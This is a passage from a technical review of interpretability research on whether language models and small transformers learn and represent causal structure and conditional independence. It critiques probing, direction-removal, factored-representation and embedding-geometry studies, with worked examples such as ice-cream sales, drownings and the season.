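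### Does the model use the information?

Ding and Zhang next looked for the direction in which the hidden states of the paired prompts differ. They subtracted the hidden state of each reversed prompt from that of its original and stacked the differences d₁, d₂, … as the rows of a matrix. They used singular value decomposition to find the unit vector v that best accounts for these differences by maximising the sum of (dᵢ · v)². They projected v out of a hidden state h by replacing h with h − (v · h)v.

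They did this in the last layer of Qwen 7B for 30 pairs and measured how much the next-word probabilities differed between the two prompts in each pair.

| Removed from the hidden state | Change in the difference between outputs |
|---|---|
| The direction v | −96.3% |
| The same kind of direction, found from stories with nonsense names | −31.7% |
| Linearly readable information about the label | −21.6% |
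| A random direction | +0.7% |

They conclude that the model uses v to compare the two prompts. But v is by construction the direction in which the two prompts differ most, and in the last layer the hidden state alone determines the next-word probabilities. Removing v will therefore make the outputs more alike whether the prompts differ in causal direction, politeness or anything else.

The other rows count against v representing causal direction. Stories with nonsense names also have causes and effects, so a general representation of direction should appear in them too. If information about the label produced the difference in outputs, erasing that information should have removed most of the difference.

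Changing only the component along v hardly affected the model's answers. Ding and Zhang also took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole hidden state with one from a commonsense question that it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 answers, but only because the commonsense question's answer happened to be right for those questions too. They made the replacement after the last layer, where the original prompt can no longer influence the next word, so the model gave the commonsense question's answer.

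Removing one direction from a hidden state also doesn't remove the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained new probes after such removals and found that they nearly always matched the original probes' accuracy. Suppose a hidden state stores the same bit twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Projecting that copy out leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second copy. The model's performance may collapse or stay the same depending on which copy the model uses, but the information is still there in both cases.

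Jiang instead keeps fitting probes and removing their directions until no linear probe beats chance, then deletes all of those directions at once in the running model. For comparison, Jiang also deletes the same number of random directions. On a task that required tracking whether a string so far contained an odd number of ones, removing a single direction from the pretrained model Mamba lowered its accuracy by 0.02%, while removing the full set eliminated nearly all of it. The check therefore also matters for negative results, such as the finding that the bracket networks stayed accurate after nesting depth was erased. Ding and Zhang do not report refitting their probe after projecting out v.

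### Readable early, but with little effect

How long a model takes to use information that a probe can read is the subject of Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*. The experiments used six sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models whose developer published copies from many stages of training. At eight of these stages, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, Xun measured three things:

- how well a probe could read a target property from the hidden states
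- how well the model's own output scores separated the right answers from the wrong ones
- how much the score of the right answer changed when Xun pushed the hidden state along the probe's direction

The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored at least 0.990 from step 1,000 in every model. The equivalent score for the output improved much more slowly. In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, it rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last stage.

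In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, pushing along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing in a random direction. In four, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the right answer less likely. It made the right answer more likely only once, in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect had gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 would cross the threshold by chance. According to the paper's subtitle, representations "Become Readable Before They Become Causal", but Xun found no lasting effect at any stage, so the lag could last for all of training or longer.

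The strength of this evidence for unused knowledge depends on the size of the push. Random pushes of the same length typically moved the answer's score by only 0.004 to 0.033, depending on the model, so edits of this size had little effect in any direction. Xun reports that stronger pushes within the range tested made no difference. The study also has no untrained model for comparison. A property that a probe can read almost perfectly after 1,000 steps may be a surface feature of the prompt that a random network would also preserve.

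The properties concerned the format of answers, not causes and effects, and some tasks included distracting or misleading cues. The study is therefore relevant to causal direction only as a warning that a hidden-state direction can be good for reading a property but useless for changing the output. Xun also preregistered two predictions about when the ability to steer a model emerges, but both tests were inconclusive. A smaller replication on another model family, OLMo 2, gave similar but weaker results.

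In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) calculate, without using a probe, which change to a hidden state would most raise the score of one continuation relative to another, such as "are" relative to "is". Their method changes the output more reliably than methods that use probes, as one would expect, since they choose the change for its effect on the output. For the same reason, changing the model's answer to a causal question this way would not show where, or whether, the model represents causal direction.

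### Could predicting words teach a model about causes?

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues on philosophical grounds that training should lead language models to learn causal structure. The argument rests on the method of difference, an old account of how experiments work. If two situations differ in only one respect, and an effect occurs in one but not the other, that respect is relevant to the effect. For example, someone in an unfamiliar room can learn which switch controls a lamp by flipping one switch at a time.

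In a language model, the effect is the next word and the earlier words are the circumstances. In the sentence "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'", replacing "German" with "French", or "dog" with "cat", changes which word should come last, but replacing "word" with "token" doesn't. A model that gets this wrong will predict some training sentences badly, so training should teach it which changes matter.

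Pietsch supports this with a short calculation. Suppose a certain word follows a given context in a share y of N cases, and the model gives it probability x. The total training loss is

−N [y ln x + (1 − y) ln(1 − x)],

which is smallest when x = y. A well-trained model's probabilities therefore match the frequencies in its text, and comparing them shows which words make a difference.

The paper reports no experiments on models. It describes how training and network design fit the theory and cites the success of language models as support, but that success is also compatible with other accounts of how they learn.

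The theory does explain how a model might learn conditional independence between words. An earlier word makes no difference to the next word if the two are independent given the rest of the text. Pietsch's example is rain, which wets the street and also makes people wear raincoats. If the text already mentions that it rained, a model should learn to ignore the raincoats when it predicts whether the street is wet.

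Direction is harder, because making a difference to a prediction works both ways. By Bayes' rule,

P(wet | rain) / P(wet) = P(rain | wet) / P(rain),

so if rain makes a wet street three times as probable, a wet street makes rain three times as probable. Flipping a switch reveals a cause because someone intervenes on the switch, whereas a model in training only observes which words occur together. Pietsch also notes that the method works in the same way for causes and for definitions, so it cannot by itself tell a model which of its links are causal.

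### From a direction to a graph

Even a perfect probe for the direction between two variables would reveal much less than a causal graph. Suppose it correctly showed that A comes before B, and B before C. Each of the three possible arrows could still be present or absent, which leaves eight graphs. Two of these, the chain A → B → C and the same chain with an extra arrow from A to C, imply different independences. With five variables, a known order leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024, graphs.

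Ding and Zhang's six families come closer to testing for a causal graph, since they separate direct effects from common causes. But they involve only two or three variables, and the prompt supplies the relations between them. The probe also found nothing missing from the model's answers, except where Mistral made errors with terse wording. To show that hidden states encode conditional independence, a probe would have to stay accurate when X and Y are fixed and only Z changes, in wordings it was not trained on. To show that the model uses this information, researchers would have to change the hidden state and find that the model's answers to several different questions change as the new graph implies. Such tests are easier to score when researchers train a model on data whose causal structure they chose.

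## Do transformers trained on data of known structure learn that structure?

Nobody can write down the causal graph behind the text of the internet, so researchers who probe a large language model have no certain answers to check their results against. If they write the program that generates the training data, they know every variable and every causal link. They can also calculate the best possible prediction after any sequence of tokens, and they can change the process and observe the effect. Small transformers trained on such data learn much of the structure, but different experiments test different parts of it.

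### Following a robot that the text doesn't show

Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter model on a million texts about a robot on an 8×8 grid. Each text gives the starting grid, the final grid, and a program of six to ten actions that turns the first into the second. The robot can move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. In the causal graph, each grid depends on the previous grid and the latest action. The grids between the first and the last are latent variables, which help to generate the text but never appear in it.

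Tracking these grids can help the model predict actions. For example, if the robot is one square short of its final position, a model that tracks this can predict that the last action is "move". After training, the model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new tasks.

Jin and Rinard then trained probes to read the robot's position and direction from the hidden states after each action. But a probe might compute the position itself from traces of the starting grid and the actions. To test for this, they invented a second world in which "turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward and "move" turns it right. They ran the same programs under these rules and trained new probes on the results, without having to train a second language model. The altered rules are exactly as complicated as the real ones, so a probe that computed the position itself should do equally well in both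 worlds. Any better performance under the real rules must come from what the language model learned in training.

They also separated program lengths for which the training texts show the resulting grid from lengths for which they never do. The approximate results for two kinds of non-linear probe were:

| Program lengths | Probe | Accuracy, real rules | Advantage over altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|
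| Shown in training | 1 hidden layer | 48% | 12 points |
| Shown in training | 2 hidden layers | 51% | 15 points |
| Not shown | 1 hidden layer | 52% | 4 points |
| Not shown | 2 hidden layers | 58% | 7 points |

The model learned something about where the robot is, including for lengths it never saw. But the probes keep most of their accuracy under the altered rules, and accuracy alone would have ranked the two sets of lengths in the wrong order. The advantage of the true rules also depends on how the rules are altered. It disappeared when Jin and Rinard only swapped left and right, probably because the robot then usually ends up at the mirror image of its true position, which a probe can calculate from the true one.

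These probes test for the values of latent variables, and a hidden state can encode the robot's position without encoding anything about what causes it. In the grid world, later grids don't depend on earlier actions once the current grid is known. The model could exploit this conditional independence, but the experiment doesn't test whether it does.

### Learning that a common cause separates its effects

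Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) test conditional independence directly in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*. Their training data consist of groups of three tokens, one for a common cause and one for each of its two effects, in random order. Each variable has two values, each with its own symbol. There are three separate sets of symbols, in which each effect matches the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The 0.8 set is like the earlier example, where high ice-cream sales and drownings go with summer. They trained 45 tiny networks, each with 4,051 parameters.

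After seeing the cause and one effect, each network had to predict the other effect. The prediction should depend only on the cause, and it did, to within the networks' general error. Changing the cause shifted the predicted probability by 0.56 on average, close to the correct 0.60.

When the two effects come first, the network has to infer the cause. With the ice-cream numbers, the probability of summer is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94% if there are high sales and a drowning, and 50% if only one of the two occurs. Mohammadpour and Franke left this kind of inference out of the training data for one set of symbols. The networks still did far better on it than a random baseline, although their error was about ten times their overall average. Their hidden states contained a running estimate of the evidence about the cause, and changing this estimate altered the predictions roughly as Bayes' rule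 requires.

The predictions of these networks therefore satisfy a conditional independence, and the networks use an internal estimate of the common cause. They cannot have learned the direction of the causal arrows, because the tokens come in random order and a Markov equivalent chain would produce the same data.

### One joint representation or one for each part?

With many hidden variables, a network also has to store its uncertainty about all of them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, February 2026) compares two ways of doing this when several processes, called factors, together generate the tokens. A joint representation has a probability for every combination of the factors' states. A factored representation has separate probabilities for each factor, stored in its own subspace (a set of directions in the hidden state) at right angles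 to the others.

The probabilities of a factor with d states must sum to one, so d − 1 numbers determine them. For N factors, the two representations need

joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1 dimensions

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1) dimensions.

Representing five factors with three states each takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions jointly, but only 5 × 2 = 10 if each factor is represented separately. For ten such factors, the numbers are 59,048 and 20.

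Whether factoring loses information depends on conditional independence. Suppose two hidden switches are each equally likely to be on or off, and a token indicates that both are on. In one version, the report about each switch is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other report. In the other, a random one of the four possible reports replaces the whole token 20% of the time.

| Probability after the report | Separate errors | Shared error |
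|---|---|---|
| First switch on | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Second switch on | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both on | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Second on, given that the first is on | 0.90 | 0.94 |

A factored representation contains only the first two rows. With separate errors, the switches are independent given the token, so multiplying the first two rows gives the third row. A shared error makes the switches dependent, because if the report is right about the first switch, it is less likely to be a random report and so more likely to be right about the second. The factored representation loses this connection, which can make later predictions worse.

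Shai and colleagues prove the general version. If the factors start out independent and each token updates every factor separately, the factors remain independent given any sequence of tokens. This holds even if the factors influence each other, as long as they do so only through what the tokens reveal.

### What the networks did

The experiments combined three copies of a process called Mess3 with two copies of one called Bloch Walk. Mess3 has three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step. Bloch Walk emits one of four symbols and has no finite set of hidden states, but tracking it also takes two dimensions, so the counts of 242 and 10 still apply. At each step, the five symbols, one from each process, combine into one of 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. Nothing about a token shows which five symbols it stands for, or that there are five.

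Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next token and counted how many directions accounted for 95% of the variation in their hidden states. The count fell from about 100 before training to 11 after. The factored representation would take up 10 directions and the joint one 135. The main network's hidden states had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation, so this result alone would not show that training favors the factored one. But networks with 480 dimensions also learned the factored representation.

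To find each factor's subspace, they varied that factor's symbols while keeping the other four factors fixed, and looked at how the hidden states changed. If the subspaces are at right angles, their dimensions should add up to the dimension of all the data together. The sum was 14 and the data had 12 dimensions, so the separation was good but not perfect. The two main directions for each factor at first overlapped heavily with those of the others, but the overlap fell sharply for all ten pairs of factors. Even the vectors that the network assigns to tokens before the first layer came to reflect the five hidden symbols.

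In another experiment, the factors formed a chain in which earlier factors influenced later ones. The networks again used about 10 dimensions. The number of dimensions reflects whether factors are independent given the tokens, so it can't distinguish factors that never affect each other from factors that affect each other through the tokens. It also doesn't show which factors influence which.

Shai and colleagues then broke conditional independence by replacing between 0.1% and 50% of the tokens with random ones, as in the shared-error example. At every level, the networks first dropped to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to that with up to 5% random tokens, but with 10% or more they gradually used more dimensions and made better predictions. The variation in their hidden states still looked more factored than joint.

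They conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring, even when it reduces accuracy. In the runs without noise, the hidden states first shrank to fewer dimensions than the factored representation needs, then expanded to match it. The early drop may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to start with few dimensions whatever the data. Counting dimensions by variation can also miss directions in which the hidden states vary little but that still affect the predictions. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads tokens one at a time, showed the same bias less sharply. One with 64 dimensions settled at using about 16 of them instead of 10.

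### How training can write a graph into attention

These experiments show what training produces but not how. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) explain how, with a proof for a simple case. They analyze attention, in which a transformer layer gives each token a weighted average of information from earlier tokens.

In the task, a fixed causal graph links the positions in a sequence. For example, position 5 might depend on position 3 in every sequence. The rule changes from one sequence to the next. It is a table that gives the probability of each token for each value of its direct cause. The last token is random, and the network must predict what the rule would produce from it. The network has to find earlier places where the same token was a cause and check which tokens it produced, which it can do only if it has learned which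 positions the graph links.

Training by gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in the direction that reduces its error fastest. In the proof, this happens in the following steps:

1. Each position begins by attending equally to all positions up to its own.
2. The first adjustment strengthens attention between positions whose tokens are associated. For a token Y and its direct cause X, the strength of this push is proportional to the sum, over all pairs of values, of P(X, Y)² / (P(X) P(Y)), minus 1. This is a measure of dependence called χ² mutual information, and it is zero if X and Y are independent.
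3. No other earlier position gets as strong a push. Its token is connected to Y only through X, and information can only be lost along the way.
4. Attention to the direct cause therefore grows fastest, until it takes up nearly all of the position's attention. Positions with no cause get almost no push in any direction and keep attending equally.
5. The second layer then learns to compare the last token with the causes that the first layer has found. It attends to the positions where they match and averages the tokens there.

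In the ice-cream example, suppose every text gives the season, then the sales, then whether anyone drowned. The formulas in the proof give a push of 0.36 on attention from the drowning token towards the season and 0.22 towards the sales. Although sales and drownings are correlated, the drowning token ends up attending to the season, their common cause.

The proof assumes that each position has at most one direct cause, that most of the network's weights are fixed at zero, and that the two layers are trained one after the other. In experiments, Nichani and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained all the weights. They also tested positions with several causes, a case for which they have no proof. The network then used several attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation), and each learned a different cause.

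The network doesn't have to work out the direction of any arrow, because causes always come before their effects in these sequences and the network can only attend backwards. The measure of dependence in step 2 is the same in both directions. Mohammadpour and Franke object that the design makes it hard to distinguish causal links inside the model from those in the process that generated the data, since the two coincide whenever each token depends on a fixed earlier position. In ordinary text, a cause can appear anywhere, including after its effect, as in "the street was wet because it had rained".

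*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) has a similar limitation. It reports that two ways of measuring how much a transformer's prediction depends on each input agree closely, especially for linear data. One of them changes an input and records the effect on the prediction, but this intervenes on the model's input, not on the world.

### Prediction also rewards using effects

When a variable's effects can appear before it in the training data, training encourages a network to predict it from both its causes and its effects. Arpit (2026), in *CausalNTP*, generated data from a fixed graph. Each variable's value depends on its direct causes, but its sign then flips with a small probability, such as 10%. In some of the training data, effects could come before their causes. Because a variable's effects depend on its value after any flip, they help to reveal whether a flip occurred.

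Arpit proves that the best predictor with access to these effects has a lower training error than one that ignores them, but is worse at estimating the value before the flip. Trained transformers behaved the same way. Arpit also found that the networks did not learn to rely only on direct causes even when causes came first in the training data.

Arpit calls this a learning deficiency, but using a variable's effects is correct for prediction, since knowing its direct causes does not make it independent of its effects. Someone who knows the forecast and reads that the street is wet should still become more confident that it rained. A network that ignored the wet street would get the graph's conditional independences wrong. The result still shows that predicting well and relying on causes are different goals, and that ordinary training rewards only the first.

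### What an agent must know to cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions after a large enough range of changes to that environment.

Suppose a beach operator can insure against a drowning, and the premium is 60% of the payout, so insurance is worth buying only if a drowning is more than 60% likely. Then the city gives ice cream away. As in the earlier example, the probability of a drowning is then 50% if the true graph is the fork and 68% if it is the chain from sales to season to drownings. The operator should therefore buy insurance only if the chain is true. Since the two graphs are Markov equivalent, an operator who always decides correctly after such changes must have information that distinguishes between Markov equivalent graphs.

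By combining changes, one can also recover the probabilities. Suppose that with probability q a drowning is certain, and otherwise the city gives ice cream away. If an optimal operator starts buying insurance at q = 0.2, the probability p of a drowning after the giveaway must satisfy

0.2 + 0.8p = 0.6,

so p = 0.5. The proof extends this idea to whole graphs, by finding the mixtures of changes at which the agent's best decision switches.

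If the agent is optimal, its decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects how well it does. If the agent is slightly less than optimal, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may lack weak arrows. The model's errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall while that shortfall is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

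The theorem holds for almost all environments, with exceptions that require finely balanced probabilities. It has three main conditions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that matter to its success. Buying insurance, for example, mustn't make drownings more likely.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so that no single choice is always right.
- The agent does well after every mixture of local interventions, on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, such as forcing it to one value. The agent may be told which intervention has occurred.

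### Does predicting text meet these conditions?

A model being trained to predict the next word meets the first condition because its predictions don't change the text it is learning from. It meets the second because the best prediction depends on how the text comes about. A chatbot doesn't meet the first condition, since its replies affect what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on that extension.

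Training doesn't guarantee the third condition, because it rewards a model for predicting existing text, not for predicting well after someone intervenes on the processes behind that text. A low training error is therefore not enough to apply the theorem. Richens and Everitt note more generally that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, whatever its incentives.

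Text reports many experiments and changes in circumstances, and users can tell the model in a prompt that an intervention has taken place. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would still require some causal knowledge, though less than the full graph. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) found, with synthetic data, that the diversity of the training data was one of the main factors in whether transformers could answer counterfactual questions. So a language model might need causal knowledge about subjects for which its training text describes many interventions, but we can't tell from the theorem how much.

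In this theorem, a robust agent has "learned" the causal graph if someone who saw its decisions after all these changes could reconstruct the graph. The theorem doesn't establish where the agent would store its causal model, and a linear probe might be unable to read any of the graph's arrows from the agent's hidden states. For language models, the theorem supports testing behaviour after many different interventions, because a model whose decisions imply a badly wrong graph must do poorly after at least one of them.

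### What carries over to large language models?

When each token depends only on the one before it, the network in Nichani and colleagues' proof learns an induction head, a mechanism that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what came next. Earlier research had linked induction heads to language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. But an induction head relies on which token follows which, and this need not match any causal relation between the things the tokens describe.

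The main reason to expect large models to represent factors separately is that this takes far fewer dimensions than representing them jointly. A hidden state with 10,000 dimensions has room for a joint representation of at most eight three-state factors, since nine would need 19,682 dimensions. It has room for 5,000 such factors if they are represented separately. Shai and colleagues think this puts frontier models under extreme pressure to factor what they learn.

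This is a good reason to doubt that a large model has one joint representation of everything, but it doesn't show that every concept has its own subspace. A model could represent a few closely related concepts jointly and keep the rest separate. Concepts in ordinary text are rarely independent given the preceding text. The experiments with random tokens are probably the better guide to such cases. In those experiments, the networks moved away from pure factoring when the dependence was strong enough and training continued.

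The methods are also hard to apply to models trained on internet text. Shai and colleagues knew that there were five factors, could calculate the right probabilities for each, and could vary one while holding the others fixed. Nobody has a list of the factors behind internet text, and changing one concept in a passage usually changes others too. Researchers would have to propose which concepts might be independent, and in which contexts, before they could check whether the model gives them separate subspaces.

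## Do a model's features reflect which concepts are independent?

Researchers looking for independence in a model trained on ordinary text have to start from the model's own representations. They work with features, which are quantities that are simple to compute from the hidden states and seem to stand for concepts. A feature is often a direction, so researchers can compare two features by the angle between them. The usual measure is the cosine, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. If orthogonal features stood for independent concepts, the cosine would provide a simple test of independence.

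### Why a concept might have a single direction

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) describe an idealised language, the "latent conditional model", where every concept is a yes-or-no variable. The text so far fixes some concepts, and the next token settles all of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open until "king" or "queen" follows. An undirected graph links the concepts, and each concept is independent of all the others given its neighbours.

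A language model gives token y after text x a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the last hidden state and g(y) is a vector that the model learns for the token. The odds between two tokens therefore depend only on the difference between their vectors:

ln [P(king | x) / P(queen | x)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)).

If gender is independent of every other concept, the odds of male to female are the same after every text that leaves gender open. Then g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same dot product with each of those hidden states, so they can differ only in directions that those hidden states don't use. Apart from such directions, the two differences, which the paper calls steering vectors, are parallel. The argument has a small gap because it relies on the usual odds between "man" and "woman" even after a text about a ruler. In this idealised language,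 such a text rules out both words, so their odds are undetermined.

The paper proves a weaker result for dependent concepts. If a concept has k neighbours in the graph, its steering vectors fit into at most 2ᵏ dimensions, again ignoring some directions. In the ice-cream example, sales have one neighbour, the season, so the limit is two dimensions. The season has two neighbours, so its limit is four.

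In simulations, however, the steering vectors for each concept were nearly parallel even when the concepts were dependent. Jiang and colleagues drew random graphs with three to seven concepts and trained small models on data from them. The average cosine between token differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. They attribute this to gradient descent. After a text that establishes the gender as male, "queen" has a probability of zero, which the formula above can approach but never reach. Training therefore keeps increasing the dot product, which pulls all the differences for gender towards the direction that best separates male texts from female ones. Their proof covers only a simplified part of training.

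### Right angles without independence

The paper also has a theorem that if the graph separates two concepts, the token difference for one is at right angles to the change in the hidden state when the text fixes the other. The same calculation works for dependent concepts, so the theorem does not establish the hoped-for link between angles and independence.

Suppose each token names both a season and a level of ice-cream sales. Before the text indicates either one, "summer, high" has probability 0.4 and "summer, low" has 0.1, so the odds are 4 to 1. Once the text establishes that it is summer, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the odds are still 4 to 1. The dot product between the hidden state and the difference between the two tokens' vectors is ln 4 both times, so the change in the hidden state is at right angles to that difference, even though sales depend heavily on the season. This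 happens because each token specifies a value for every concept, so learning something that is true of both tokens can't change the odds between them.

The theorem implies that the two concepts' own directions are orthogonal only if each concept also has a single direction, the same for tokens and for hidden states. With enough dimensions, the simulated models learned nearly orthogonal directions for different concepts whether or not the graph linked them. The dependences were fairly mild, with all conditional probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7.

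Jiang and colleagues suggest that the length of the vectors explains the result. Training makes the vectors long, while the dot products between different concepts stay moderate because the data determine them. If two vectors have a dot product of 1.4, their cosine is 0.35 when each has length 2, but only 0.014 when each has length 10. The dot product still reflects the dependence, but someone who looked only at the angle would miss it.

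They then tested LLaMA-2 7B, an open model Meta released in 2023, with 27 concepts such as male to female, singular to plural and French to Spanish. Token differences for the same concept were noticeably aligned, and those for different concepts were almost orthogonal. This matches the simulations, but it isn't evidence that the angles track independence, because nobody measured which of the 27 concepts depend on each other. Two random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional hidden space would also be almost orthogonal, with a typical cosine of only about 0.016.

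Some angles follow from how the researchers defined the concepts. Three of the 27 are verb to third person ("add" to "adds"), verb to "-ing" form, and "-ing" form to third person. The third difference is the first minus the second. If the first two were equally long and orthogonal, the third would have a cosine of about 0.7 with the first and −0.7 with the second, regardless of the statistics of English verbs.

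The other prediction was that changing a concept in the text moves the hidden state in the same direction as the matching token difference. For pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.042 when the concepts matched and 0.011 when they didn't. The directions are somewhat aligned, but far less than in the simulations.

### Orthogonal once a third direction is removed

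Conditional independence involves a third variable, and a single angle has no place for one. Jiang, Aragam and Veitch (2023), in *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality*, therefore compare angles before and after removing a direction. Two vectors are partially orthogonal given a third if they are at right angles once we subtract from each its component along the third. Take

z = (1, 0, 0), x = (1, 1, 0), y = (1, 0, 1).

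The dot product of x and y is 1. Removing their components along z leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose dot product is 0. So x and y overlap only along z, just as two effects of a common cause are related only through that cause. In the paper's example, "eggplant" and "tomato" should be independent given "vegetable".

The same geometry can resemble explaining away. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are orthogonal, but after we remove each vector's component along (1, 1, 1), their cosine is −0.5.

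In statistics, when each vector lists one variable's values across many cases, measured from their average, the cosine between two vectors is the correlation of the variables. The cosine after removing a third vector from both is their partial correlation. If the variables jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a partial correlation of zero means that the two are independent given the third. The precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix, also shows conditional independence. *Joint Precision Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a zero entry in this matrix means that two Gaussian variables are independent given all the others.

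For embeddings, partial orthogonality is only analogous to conditional independence, because the numbers in a word's embedding (the vector a model assigns to it) are not measurements of a variable across cases. Jiang, Aragam and Veitch justify the analogy by showing that partial orthogonality follows several of the same general rules as conditional independence. One such rule is that if x is independent of y given z, then y is independent of x given z.

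But partial orthogonality also obeys a rule that probabilistic independence does not. A vector at right angles to two others is at right angles to every linear combination of them. When two fair coins are tossed, whether they match is independent of each coin alone but determined by the two together, so three vectors cannot represent these relationships.

### What the embeddings showed

The experiments used CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that matches images with captions. It doesn't predict the next token, so the results apply to language models only by extension. Jiang, Aragam and Veitch took nine categories with ten words each and removed the direction of each category's name. Removing a category's direction reduced the similarities between its words more than those between other words. One understandable exception was that removing "food" also made drinks less similar to each other.

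The drop is weaker evidence of independence than it appears. If z has length 1, removing it lowers the dot product of x and y by exactly (x · z)(y · z), which is large whenever both words resemble z. So the result confirms that "vegetable" resembles the names of vegetables. Independence would require the remaining similarity to be close to zero, but the experiment measured the size of the drop.

The paper also looks for each word's Markov boundary, a smallest set of other words that makes the word independent of all the rest. The strict definition is almost useless for embeddings. With 49,815 words and far fewer dimensions, a word's vector is usually an exact combination of other words' vectors. The vectors in its boundary must then combine to reproduce it exactly, which leaves nothing to compare with the remaining words, and several different sets can do this equally well.

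Jiang, Aragam and Veitch relax the definition to require only that the remaining cosines with all other words average zero. Their method picks a few candidate words and searches for the subset that brings the average closest to zero. The average was 0.345 with one candidate, 0.054 with five, and 0.008 with ten. Large positive and negative cosines could cancel in such an average, and removing any ten words might lower it considerably if all the embeddings share a common component.

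The sets they found make sense. The boundary of "car" was closer to "road" and "vehicle" than to "sea" and "boat". In general, a word's boundary was closer to a short description of the word than random sets were. For "eggplant", removing "purple" and "vegetable" worked best among the pairs the paper illustrates.

The paper also proves that, for any probability distribution, one can construct vectors whose partial orthogonalities all correspond to real conditional independences. The construction needs as many dimensions as there are variables, though fewer can be enough if the correspondence only has to hold approximately. The proof does not show that training produces such vectors. Jiang (2025), whose thesis *Geometric and Algebraic Structures in Foundation Model Representations* includes this work, leaves open whether CLIP's embeddings preserve the structure of its training data.

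### What else affects the angles

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studied how the angles between features relate to correlations in a case where both were known. The researchers recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text, then trained a small network to compress these records and reconstruct them. With 200 dimensions, related words clustered together, which lets "December" help to reconstruct "Christmas" because the two words often occur in the same passages. With 800 dimensions the clusters weakened, but they returned when the training penalised large weights.

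In a smaller test with 12 features whose correlations form a circle, like those of the months, the angles between features changed with the number of dimensions, although the correlations in the data stayed the same. With fewer than six dimensions, the features lay in a circle. With six to ten, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. With twelve, each feature was at right angles to all the others. So a right angle between two features may mean only that the network had enough dimensions to keep them apart.

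Angles in the last layer also depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A model's predictions depend on the dot products f(x) · g(y), which stay the same if we transform all the hidden states by an invertible matrix and the token vectors by its inverse transpose. Such a change can turn the perpendicular token directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71, without altering any prediction. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the general point that the overlap between features depends on the rule used to measure it. The training objective doesn't favour any of these coordinate systems, though gradient descent may, as the simulations above suggest.

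### Graphs of features that are active together

Another approach looks at when features are active rather than at their angles. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Most features are zero on any given token. An informal 2026 experiment, which its author calls a proof of concept, tried to find which features depend on each other after accounting for the rest.

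The method predicts each feature's activation from those of the other features that correlate with it most. It chooses the coefficients b to minimise

the sum of squared errors + λ × the sum of |b|.

This is LASSO regression. The second term penalises every non-zero coefficient, so most become exactly zero, and λ controls how many stay non-zero. In the example with z, x and y, predicting x from y alone gives y a coefficient of ½. If z is also available, ordinary regression gives z a coefficient of 1 and y a coefficient of 0, because y doesn't improve the prediction once z is included. The experiment drew a link between two features only if each helped to predict the other.

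With about 131,000 features, many links will appear by chance. The experiment therefore ran the procedure on 30 random samples of web text, then again on each sample with every feature's activations shuffled separately, which preserves how often a feature is active but destroys its relation to other features. In layer 10 of Google's open model Gemma 2 27B, 204,609 links appeared at least once, compared with about 196,000 expected by chance. But 57,047 appeared at least twice, compared with about 2,000 expected by chance, and 302 appeared in all 30 samples.

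The 302 most stable links formed one large cluster and many small ones. Some small clusters grouped possessive pronouns or uses of "has been", and most of the smallest contained near-duplicates of one feature. The strength of a stable link was only weakly related to the cosine between the two features' directions, which is a further reason not to infer dependence from angles. However, this comparison included only linked features, so it can't show how well angles separate linked pairs from unlinked ones.

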